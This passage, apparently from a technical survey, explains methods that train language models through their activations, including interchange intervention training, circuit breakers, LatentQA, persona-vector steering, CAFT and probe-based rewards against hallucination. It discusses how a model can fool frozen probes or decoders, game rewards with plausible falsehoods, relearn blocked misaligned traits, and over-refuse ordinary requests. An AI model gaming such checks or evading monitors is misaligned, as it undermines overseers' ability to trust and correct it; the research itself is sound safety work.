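If L_swap is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching swaps in the two always give the same answer. Real networks rarely achieve this, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that computes "A and B". It was right on all four possible inputs but failed 6 of 32 swaps, and a single IIT update fixed all six failures.

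Some swaps put a network in a state that no ordinary input could produce. IIT trains the network on such states, so the kinds of swap used in training meet Madsen and colleagues' second condition for interventions.

### Digits, commands and sentences

Geiger and colleagues first tested IIT on images of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer that determines which of the other three is the answer. Some digits never appeared in certain positions during training. For example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. They used ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and assigned each digit to the matching quarter of an early layer. The table gives results on test images with the combinations missing from training.

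| Training | Correct answers | Correct after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Side heads that predict each digit | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| IIT, swaps within the same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Extra images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT, swaps between positions too | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, with side heads | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Side heads alone did not improve generalisation, although they supervised the same activations. But IIT also failed until it included swaps between positions, such as inserting the activations for a bottom-left 2 into the top-right quarter. These swaps give later layers the combinations missing from the training images. Swapping the digits in the images themselves has a similar effect and came within about three points of IIT. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the knowledge that a digit means the same in every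 position, not from applying that knowledge inside the network.

*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) later adapted this kind of swap to teach language models about the letters within their tokens, for tasks such as unscrambling words.

In the second experiment, a network received a command such as "walk to the small cylinder" and produced a series of moves on a grid. The causal model's variables were the target's size, colour and shape, and its distance from the agent in each direction. The figures are the share of move sequences that were entirely correct when the test used kinds of command or route that were missing from training.

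| Training | New colour combination | New size combination | New direction | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Side heads | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| IIT | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| IIT with side heads | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

IIT alone clearly outperformed side heads on only one test, the one with new size combinations. Combining the two methods gave the best results on all four tests, perhaps because side heads help a network form the right variables and the swaps teach it to use them. The combined method still got about three-quarters of the longer routes wrong.

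The third experiment shows most clearly what swaps add. BERT had to judge whether one artificial sentence entailed or contradicted another. After training on extra sentences, made by exchanging phrases, it answered perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy, which means its computation did not match the causal model. IIT made the computation match, bringing both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100% when the researchers placed the variable in layer 6 or later. High interchange accuracy is expected because IIT trains for it, but the researchers measured it on new sentences.

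### Explaining one classifier with another

For most language tasks, nobody can write a program that gives the right answer after a swap. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) instead used restaurant reviews that crowd workers had rewritten to change a single aspect, such as the food. The goal was to predict how a classifier's star rating for a review would change if one aspect had been worse.

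The researchers trained a second model, the proxy, to give the same ratings as the classifier. They reserved part of one of its activations (192 numbers in BERT) for each of four concepts: food, service, noise and ambiance. To represent worse food, they copied the food numbers from any review that complained about food into the proxy's run on the original review. They then trained the proxy to match the classifier's rating of the rewritten review.

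For BERT, the error in the predicted change fell from 0.74 with the best earlier method to 0.45. But a simpler proxy, which received the change as an extra input token and had no supervised activations, also had an error of 0.45. The swaps were more useful when a proxy had to predict changes in its own ratings. In a GPT-2 version trained on existing reviews with the right combination of opinions instead of rewritten reviews, the error was 0.41 with swaps and 0.55 with the extra token.

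The proxies rated reviews about as well as the original classifiers, so a developer could use one in place of the classifier. With BERT, the F1 score was 0.69 for the proxy trained with swaps and 0.70 for the classifier. There is also some evidence that the swaps separated the concepts. In one sample review, the proxy's noise activations responded most to "loud", while those of a model trained with side heads did not. However, the proxy's service activations also responded to "delicious".

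### A larger model in place of the causal model

The causal model can also be another neural network, such as the teacher in distillation. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) aligned the layers of a 6-layer student with those of a 12-layer BERT teacher. They made the same swap in both models and trained the student to match the teacher's output.

| Measure | Ordinary distillation | With swaps |
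|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 15.7 | 13.6 |
| Language understanding (GLUE) | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Exact answers to questions (SQuAD) | 70.2% | 72.0% |

These gains are small but probably real, since they are averages over 15 runs. The swaps require extra runs of both models, and the researchers matched the training data but not the computation. The method makes the student somewhat more reliable but not more interpretable, because the teacher's own activations are unlabeled.

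### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent applications are still small compared with current language models. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses IIT in networks that predict blood sugar for people with type 1 diabetes.

In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) trained a system of about 450 million parameters to explain the decisions of classifiers that combine images and text, such as a detector of offensive memes. GPT-2 receives the classifier's hidden vector and writes an explanation. A copy of the classifier's final layers must then reach the same decision from GPT-2's token scores, and swaps must affect the copy and the original in the same way. The copy receives the full scores but users see only the words, so the scores may carry information that the explanation doesn't express, as with leakage in concept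 bottlenecks.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative of IIT to train language models to report the activations of their own neurons. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had apparently learned to guess the value from other information in the text. The researchers call this causal bypass.

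The researchers then inserted random values during training and taught the models to report those too. The reports matched inserted values much more closely, with no loss of accuracy on natural ones. They also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, where the clues used for guessing are less reliable. This is good evidence that training with inserted values changed how the models produced their reports.

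### The causal model and its location

IIT can only teach a structure that someone has chosen. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher has to supply the causal model or the alignment. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that such methods use only the causal model's output after an intervention, but that researchers typically have to specify the whole model to compute that output. Rewritten reviews avoid the need to specify the whole model, but people have to write them.

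A correct causal model may also be a poor choice. The rules (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) always give the same answer but compute different partial sums, and examples of correct addition don't show which is easier for a network to learn.

Results also depend on where in the network the variables are assigned. With the digit images, Geiger and colleagues found that assigning the variables to layers near the output didn't work, and that each quarter of the layer had to correspond to the same quarter of the image. With BERT, the first few layers gave worse results. A developer may therefore need several training runs to find a suitable location.

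Researchers can instead search a trained network for activations that fit a causal model. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses swaps to learn a function that locates a feature in a language model's activations. But if the search is flexible enough, finding a fit is little evidence that the network implements the causal model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any network can be aligned with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, and reports 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random parameters. Fixing the location before training is inconvenient, but it protects IIT from this problem because training has to fit the network to a predetermined alignment.

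### What passing the swaps leaves open

A network can succeed on the swaps it was trained on and still fail on others. In the digit experiment, IIT that swapped only within the same position reached 99.5% interchange accuracy on training images but 16.9% on test images. Tang and colleagues' models could report neurons at new positions in a text, but not neurons or layers left out of training.

Information can also reach the output by a second route. Suppose a later activation q copies half of h, and the output is h/2 + q + c. Swapping in the partial sum 9 before the network computes q gives 4.5 + 4.5 + 3 = 12, so the network passes. If the swap happens after the network computes q, q keeps its old value of 1.5 and the output is 4.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 9. The alignment includes only h, although half of the partial sum reaches the output through q.

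Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found in *InterpBench* that small transformers trained with IIT had 100% interchange accuracy on validation data, yet changing parts that had no role in the causal model often changed the answer. Their solution, Strict IIT, also swaps those parts and trains the model to keep its original answer. After this training, swapping them had little effect, though setting them to zero still changed some answers.

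Strict IIT penalises any unassigned part of the network that affects the answer, so the causal model has to cover everything the network needs for the task. This is feasible for Gupta and colleagues' models because each performs a single task. One of them, which predicts the name that should complete a sentence, has six layers and activations of only 64 numbers. A general language model performs too many tasks for anyone to write a complete causal model of it.

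## Losses and steering that move activations directly

A developer may know how some of a chatbot's activations should move even without a complete causal model. For example, two sentences with the same meaning should produce similar activations, and the activations that lead to a harmful reply should change.

### Pulling translations together

Fine-tuning data often exists in only a few languages, and the resulting skills transfer unevenly to others. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, first measured how similarly Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B represent translated sentences. They averaged each sentence's activations into one vector, then checked whether the closest vector in another language belonged to its translation. This worked best in the middle layers, but the average success rate over 1,190 language pairs was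 below 50%. Languages with better matching gained more from fine-tuning in other languages.

They therefore added a loss at the middle layer. For a sentence s and its translation t, it is

L_align = −log [ exp(sim(h_s, h_t)/τ) / Σ_v exp(sim(h_s, h_v)/τ) ]

Here h is the averaged activation and v runs over the candidate translations in the batch. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. If the right translation has a similarity of 0.8, two wrong candidates have 0.6 and 0.4, and τ is 0.1, then the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. Without the wrong candidates, a model could minimise the loss by giving every sentence the same vector.

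Training alternated between this loss and the task loss, which avoided having to choose a λ but took twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. The main task was slot filling, which means labelling parts of a command, such as the time in "wake me at six". The models learned it in five languages and were tested on 15 more. Five of those 15, including Welsh and Swahili, also had sentences paired with English for the alignment loss. A few hundred pairs were enough for the languages with little data. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, and the last column averages the matching test over layers and all 20 languages.

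| Training | Languages with task data | 15 other languages | The five aligned languages | Translations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, task only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 51.7 | 39.4% |
| Llama, with alignment | 77.0 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 73.2% |
| Qwen, task only | 76.3 | 53.5 | 41.6 | 20.9% |
| Qwen, with alignment | 77.0 | 55.3 | 46.5 | 20.5% |

Most of the benefit went to the aligned languages. The other ten gained about 0.4 points on average.

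Qwen's results don't fit the explanation that better matching causes better transfer. On slot filling, its scores rose although matching did not improve. On machine translation, matching rose from 38.8% to 75.6%, but an automatic quality score stayed the same for new languages and fell by 0.8 points for languages with training data. The matching figures for translation may be too high, because some test sentences were also in the training data. With Llama, matching and translation both improved, and the quality score for translation from English into three new languages rose from 79.6 to 80.7.

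The loss can also hurt performance. When Llama extracted names from longer texts, its F1 score fell from 83.4 to 82.4 in the languages with task data, though it rose by 0.5 points in the others. Liu and Niehues suspect that a single averaged vector works poorly for long texts. Applying the loss at layer 8 instead of layer 16 also lowered Llama's slot-filling score in new languages to 58.0, below its score without alignment.

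### Turning harmful activations away

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used the opposite kind of loss, which moves activations away from their original direction. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model can still produce the harmful text if something gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers target the activations that occur while the model produces such text.

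The method needs a frozen copy of the model and two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful replies. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, plus examples of refusals for Llama 3. If h_old is the frozen copy's activation and h_new the trained model's, the losses are

L_s = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on the circuit breaker set

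L_r = ‖h_old − h_new‖ on the retain set

L = α(1 − t/2T)·L_s + α(t/2T)·L_r

where t is the current training step, T the total number of steps and α a constant. Training starts with all the weight on L_s and ends with equal weights.

If h_old is (3, 4), L_s starts at 1 and reaches 0 when h_new is (4, −3), which has the same length as h_old but is perpendicular to it. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so a harmful reply may turn into incoherent text rather than a refusal. Moving activations towards a refusal is an option that Zou and colleagues left for future work.

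| Measure | Mistral 7B, before and after | Llama 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, asked plainly | 57.8%, 4.9% | 12.4%, 1.2% |
| The same, average of ten tests | 76.7%, 9.8% | 38.1%, 3.8% |
| Conversation quality, out of 10 | 7.60, 7.53 | 8.05, 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning, six tests | 65.4, 65.4 | 68.8, 68.3 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 2.0%, 3.4% | 2.2%, 6.2% |

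The ten tests include attempts to get around the safeguards. General ability hardly changed, but Llama refused nearly three times as many ordinary requests. Later evaluation weakened the robustness claims, and *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) concluded that the original tests may have overestimated robustness.

Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and using a probe to stop any reply whose activations looked harmful. They set the probe's threshold so that it refused about as many ordinary requests as the circuit breakers did. Averaged over five tests, a linear probe cut Mistral's rate of harmful replies from 80.6% to 19.0%, while circuit breakers cut it to 11.2%. For Llama, the probe cut the rate from 32.6% to 9.0%, and circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. Reading the activations therefore gave most of the protection that training them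 did. However, the test was easier for the probe because none of the attacks were designed to evade it.

The protection also depends on which harms the training examples cover. When the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, the model resisted that category well and others less reliably. Training on a broad category protected against more kinds of harm than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

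### A model that answers questions about activations

Circuit breakers need examples of everything developers want to suppress. *LATENTQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) develops a loss whose target is a question and answer in ordinary language. A second language model, the decoder, takes as input the activations of the model being trained and answers questions about them.

The decoder learns from examples in which an instruction shapes a model's reply. For instance, a model might be told to talk like a pirate and then asked what colour the sky is. A question about its activations could be "How will the assistant speak?", with the answer "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1-preview generated the 16,732 examples, which cover goals, personas and facts given in the prompt.

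The decoder starts as a copy of the target model, which was Llama 3 8B in the main experiments. It receives activations from the target's layer 15 in place of ordinary input and learns to answer correctly. If the activations always included those of the instruction, the decoder could just recover the instruction's words. The researchers therefore often supplied only the activations of the user's message, which contain some information about the instruction because attention carries it forward.

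The trained decoder then supplies a loss for the target model:

L = −log p(answer | activations, question)

For example, the question might be "Is the assistant biased?" and the desired answer "No". The gradient passes back through the decoder to the activations, and from there to the target model's parameters.

Pan and colleagues used this to reduce bias. They tested the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype. In one pair, for example, the alcoholics live in trailer parks in one sentence and in mansions in the other. An unbiased model would assign a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in about half of the pairs and give both sentences similar probabilities. The last column shows the average gap between the two log-probabilities.

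| Method | Stereotyped sentence more likely | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 64.3% | 4.05 |
| Instruction to be unbiased | 67.9% | 3.95 |
| Training to imitate a steering vector | 61.5% | 4.38 |
| LatentQA loss | 60.9% | 3.70 |

Only the LatentQA loss improved both measures, but the model still favoured the stereotype in about six of ten pairs. Results for sentiment were mixed. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), LatentQA's positive continuations of negative openings averaged 2.83, compared with 2.80 for a simple instruction and 3.19 for training to imitate a steering vector. For negative continuations of positive openings, where lower is better, LatentQA did best with 2.41. It also produced the most varied wording. These experiments did not measure general ability.

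Because the decoder stays fixed while the target model changes, the target could learn activations that make the decoder give the right answer without learning the right behaviour, as with the frozen probe in the first section. The bias and sentiment tests are held-out checks against this, and they show modest gains. The decoder may also be wrong, since its training answers describe the instruction rather than the activation. Pan and colleagues warn that it could learn to make things up, because nobody has true labels for what an activation means.

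### Supplying a trait during training

Fine-tuning data may teach a model a useful skill and an unwanted trait at the same time. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic proposed two uses for "persona vectors", their term for directions in activation space that represent traits such as sycophancy. The first is ordinary steering, which subtracts the vector while the model is in use. The second, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

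Steering a model toward sycophancy during training can keep it from learning to be sycophantic. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compute a vector v in the usual way, by subtracting the average activation for replies with the opposite trait from the average for replies with the trait. During training, they add εv to the activation at one layer for every token, where ε sets the strength.

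In a simple example, an activation has two numbers, the first for an unwanted trait and the second for a useful skill. The activation starts at (0, 0), and the training data fit best when the later layers receive (2, 1). The loss is half the squared distance between what those layers receive and (2, 1), so training moves the activation in proportion to the difference. The vector v is (1, 0).

| ε | Later layers first receive | Starting loss | Initial push from training | Final activation without the vector |
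|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2.5 | (+2, +1) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.5 | (0, +1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 1.0 | (−1, +1) | (−1, 1) |

With ε = 2, the vector supplies all of the trait that the data contain, so the parameters learn only the skill. With ε = 3, it supplies more of the trait than the data contain, and training pushes the trait below its original level.

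The result depends on v representing only the trait. If v were (0.8, 0.6), adding it twice would supply (1.6, 1.2), and the model would end at (0.4, −0.2). It would keep a little of the trait and fail to learn the skill.

### How closely real models follow the example

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on manipulative and cruel replies, then had another model rate how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers to new questions were, from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of 91.7. Preventative steering lowered it to 63.3 with ε = 1, 33.3 with ε = 2 and 2.8 with ε = 9. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so the reduction depends on the vector's direction.

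As in the example, the method also suppressed a habit unrelated to cruelty. When the researchers rewrote the same training replies in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals in new answers. Steering with ε = 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and stronger steering blocked the capitals as well as the cruelty.

The push from training also reversed, as in the last row of the table. Its cosine similarity with v went from 0.012 without steering to −0.021 with ε = 2. The loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, close to where the push changed sign. After training with ε = 2, the model's activations along v, measured without the vector, were 7.0 units lower than the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised them by 5.7 units.

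This model still scored 33.3 for evil answers, so it must have learned part of the trait another way. A probe measuring only position along v would rate it as less evil than the original model, which makes the persona vector a poor monitor for a model trained with it. In a separate experiment without steering, the researchers deleted the part of the gradient along v at every layer, and the score after one round of training hardly changed, at 89.6 instead of 90.0. In the two-number example, the same deletion would have prevented the trait completely.

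Preventative steering can also reduce a trait that a model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an already evil model on the same data, steering lowered the final score by 61 points compared with ordinary training. The benefit varies a lot. Steering reduced all six traits they tested on Qwen2.5 7B, but the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

### General ability and refusals

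Anthropic's persona vectors attracted interest partly because preventative steering seemed to preserve general ability. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using three models and steering strengths from 0 to 3. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points for any one model and trait, and the answers remained coherent.

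Refusals changed far more. Before steering, training on data that showed a trait had raised that trait's score to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the trait scores that remained at the highest steering strength, and how often the models trained on hallucination data complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful requests answered, without and with steering |
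|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0%, 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3%, 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2%, 6.3% |

The hallucination vector affected refusals more than it affected hallucination. Most of the effect on refusals was probably a repair, since training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened them. With steering against sycophancy, by contrast, the share of harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and the larger Qwen model did clearly worse on one of three safety tests, going from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The larger ones show that a stable MMLU score is weak evidence of whether a model has become safer.

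### Removing directions while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), also from 2025, deletes the unwanted directions during training instead of adding to them. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, give the operation as

h ← h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. If Q has the single column (1, 0), the activation (2, 1) becomes (0, 1). The deletion is part of the computation, so no gradient reaches the deleted number either. Developers stop deleting the directions once training is over.

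In the two-number example, the model again learns the skill and not the trait, but the loss stays at 2 because the later layers never receive the trait that would fit the data. Preventative steering with ε = 2 instead brings the loss to zero. Because CAFT leaves this loss in place, a real model can still lower it by learning the trait in directions that Q misses or in later layers. CAFT also doesn't remove an existing trait, so if the first number starts at 0.5, it is still 0.5 when the deletion stops.

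Researchers find the directions by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning and looking for the main patterns of change, or for SAE features that capture those patterns. A person or a language model then reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and decides which directions represent the unwanted concept.

Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with preventative steering in nine experiments on models from five families. In one experiment, the training data contained reckless advice, written in French, about extreme sports. The models were supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. On average across the nine experiments, preventative steering was among the best of the existing methods at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, and CAFT was not, though the margins of error were wide. In four experiments, the researchers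 also picked the best of three steering vectors, an advantage CAFT did not have. They also changed CAFT from its original version by finding its directions in a model trained only on the unwanted trait.

Stronger evidence that models find other routes comes from a related method. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as incorrect financial advice, makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. They selected 20 SAE features that could both cause and reverse the harm when used for steering. For features that rise with misalignment, the added loss is

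L_block = Σ max(0, z_k − z_k,old)²

where z_k is the feature's activation and z_k,old its value in a frozen copy. Features that fall with misalignment have the opposite sign. Averaged over six subjects, the loss reduced misalignment by 93%, with 2.7 percentage points more incoherent answers and a 4% drop in performance on the training task.

With further training, however, misalignment gradually returned even when the loss had a high weight. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the one with the blocked features, so changes in those later layers were not necessary for its return. They repeated their search and found new features in the same layer that could control misalignment. Blocking these as well lowered misalignment again. A short training run can therefore make this protection look more complete than it is.

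The direction of steering also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a harmful persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. In the two-number example, setting ε = −1 likewise gives the later layers too little of the trait, and training raises the first number to 3 to make up for it. In the same paper, deleting the persona direction by projection lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%.

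### What developers must know in advance

| Method | Needed before training |
|---|---|
| Middle-layer alignment | Pairs of sentences with the same meaning |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful examples, and examples that should stay unchanged |
| LatentQA | A trained decoder, then a question and the wanted answer |
| Preventative steering | A named trait, and replies with and without it |
| CAFT | Directions that changed in training, and a judgement of what they represent |

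Paired data require the least knowledge of the model. Translators can supply pairs without knowing how the model represents meaning, and each pair also shows which differences the model should ignore. Such pairs exist for few safety properties. A set of harmful examples is easier to collect, but developers have to anticipate the kinds of harm it should cover.

Extracting a persona vector takes little data, but developers must already suspect the trait. The model must also be able to show the trait when prompted, because the vector comes from its own replies. Steerling-8B does not need to extract vectors this way for its labelled concepts, because their vectors are part of the model. In three of Riché and colleagues' experiments, prompts could not reliably produce the unwanted trait, and the usual quality filter rejected every pair of replies. The researchers had to relax the filter to obtain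 a vector, and preventative steering then worked in two of the three experiments.

CAFT takes its directions from what fine-tuning changed in the model, so it could reveal a trait that nobody had thought to look for. The original version, though, requires developers to train the model once without protection, and someone has to recognise the problem among the changes before the second attempt.

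## Probe scores as rewards: reducing hallucinations with RLFR

The losses and steering vectors in the previous section change a model's activations directly. Researchers can instead use a probe to score what a model has written, based on its activations, and use that score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used such scores to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) in their paper *Features as Rewards*.

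Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can easily check the answers. Checking a biography may take a web search for every claim. Prasad and colleagues ran many of these checks in advance, trained probes to predict the results from activations, then used the probes instead of the checks. They tested the method on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

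### Four probes and their labels

The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model with access to web search. Gemma first wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts from Longfact++, a dataset of requests for detailed answers on subjects such as medicine and law. Gemini listed the factual claims in each answer, about 65 on average, and checked every claim twice. If the two checks disagreed, the researchers treated the claim as unsettled. Of roughly 5 million claims, 65.5% were supported, 22.9% unsupported, and 11.6% unsettled.

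Gemma then received each unsupported claim and could maintain, correct or retract it. A retraction only has to withdraw the wrong claim, while a correction also has to supply the right fact. Gemini graded 14.7% of Gemma's corrections and 69.4% of its retractions as successful. "Revision" below means either a correction or a retraction.

The researchers trained four probes on these labels.

| Probe | What it predicts | Layers it reads |
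|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 20 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is false | 20 and 30 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error | 20 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right claim | 20 and 30 |

On validation data, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94. Prasad and colleagues describe the probes as having very little capacity of their own, but they are more complex than the linear probes of earlier sections. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the others use attention to weight tokens. With so many labels to learn from, the probes may do part of the fact-checking themselves. That would weaken any claim about what Gemma represents, but not the case for using the probes as a reward, which only needs to be accurate.

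The probes find information that Gemma fails to express when asked. The researchers had the original Gemma write 256 revisions of each flagged claim, then picked one using either the probes' scores or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Picking by probe score resolved 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% for Gemma's ratings and 17% for a single revision with no selection. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma was not.

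### One false claim, step by step

In one test answer, the trained model wrote that the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* recruits enzymes that remove a phosphate from PI3P, a lipid that cells need to bring in lysosomes (the compartments that digest invaders). The localisation probe marked this claim, and the classification probe put the probability that it was false above the 0.7 threshold.

The model then received the claim again in a separate context and wrote 32 possible responses. Most were corrections, so the system discarded the rest and chose the correction with the highest score from the correction probe. In that correction, the model wrote that no such mechanism was known, and that cells make PI3P with the enzyme PI3 kinase and use it to recruit lysosomes. The system inserted the correction after the claim, and the model continued writing from there.

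Gemini graded the error as fixed. The correction is slightly muddled because it first denies that removing the phosphate recruits lysosomes, which was not part of the claim, but it then rejects the actual claim.

During training, each revision receives a reward. The original Gemma first judges whether the revision is readable and specific, and the relevant probe then scores it. The table applies the rules to possible revisions of the PI3P claim, using invented probe scores.

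| Revision | Probe score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a specific replacement for the error | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives a less complete replacement | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Retracts the claim | 0.80 | 0.65 × (0.80 − λ) |
| Says something is wrong but not what | not used | 0 |
| Is labelled a correction but repeats the claim | not used | 0 |
| Is unreadable | −0.2 regardless of score | −0.2 |

Here λ is a penalty on retractions, separate from the loss weight λ of earlier sections. After each step it changes by 0.2 × (r − 0.4), where r is the share of revisions that are retractions. If r is 0.6, λ rises by 0.04.

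Without such a penalty, the model could learn to retract everything. Of the false claims the probes caught, the model correctly retracted 50% and fixed only 3% after 60 training steps. By step 96, it correctly retracted 21% and fixed 10%, probably because λ had risen.

### Two ways to train on a probe's score

Let h_θ(y) be the activations that a model with parameters θ computes for a text y, and s the probe's score. If developers backpropagate through the probe, the gradient for that text is

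∇s = (∂s/∂h) · (∂h_θ(y)/∂θ)

The text stays the same, so the update raises the score by changing the activations. This is how the model in the first section could satisfy a frozen probe without changing its replies.

Reinforcement learning instead maximises the average reward over the texts that the model might write:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y)·r(y)

Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and r(y) is the reward. If r(y) does not depend on θ, only the probabilities change. Since ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π, the gradient is

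∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y)·r(y)·∇log π_θ(y)

This is an average over the model's own texts, so developers can estimate it by sampling some. The reward is only a number that multiplies the gradient of each text's log-probability, so no gradient passes back through the probe.

Suppose the model writes one of two corrections, each with a probability of 0.5, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. In practice, developers subtract the average reward, here 0.5, which leaves weights of +0.3 and −0.3. The update makes the first correction more likely and the second less likely. Subtracting a fixed number does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

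RLFR runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which reads the text that the trained model wrote. If the probes read the trained model's own activations, the reward would depend on θ and the full gradient would have a second term:

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y)·r_θ(y)·∇log π_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y)·∇r_θ(y)

The second term is backpropagation through the probe, averaged over texts. Ordinary reinforcement learning omits this term, so no update would directly optimize the activations, even if the probe read the model being trained instead of a frozen copy. But the reward could still change as the activations drifted, and the model could learn wordings that altered its activations in ways that increased the reward.

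With a frozen copy, the reward for a given text never changes, so the model has to write something different to raise its reward. If training shifted the model's activations as in the first section's example, the two corrections would still score 0.8 and 0.2.

The model could still game the reward by learning to write false corrections that the frozen copy represents in the same way as true ones. The readability checks and a penalty for drifting from earlier versions of the model make strange text less likely, but a plausible falsehood can still earn a high score. Rewards taken from activations can fail even without gradients through a probe. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, choosing a robot's actions by a reward based on SAE features raised that reward but did not improve the robot's success.

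### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the model on 999 prompts kept out of training, all about biography, medicine, law or citations. The original Gemma made 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model made 15.8. When the system also inserted revisions while the model was writing, false claims fell to 9.6 per answer. The revisions resolved 3.1 of those but wrongly revised 0.9 true claims, which left 7.4 errors per answer, 58% fewer than the original model made.

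The same calculation works for the other settings tested. The three middle columns are in percentage points of the original error count. "In the answer" means the model sees its revisions as it continues writing. In the "separate" rows, the system records the revisions without changing the answer, but the evaluation still counts an error as resolved if its revision is successful.

| Setting | Model makes fewer errors by itself | Earlier revisions prevent later errors | Errors resolved, minus true claims damaged | Total reduction |
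|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma, separate | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 6% |
| Original Gemma, in the answer | 0 | 25.9 | 5.4 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma, separate | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma, in the answer | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 57% |
| The same, best of 32 revisions | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58% |

The two totals of 31% have different causes. The original Gemma is poor at revising its claims, but including a revision in its answer makes its later claims more accurate. The trained Gemma revises much better, but it doesn't get this benefit when its revisions are separate. Its total is higher than the 22.6 points left after subtracting 35.4 from 58 because separate revisions don't prevent later errors, which leaves more errors to resolve.

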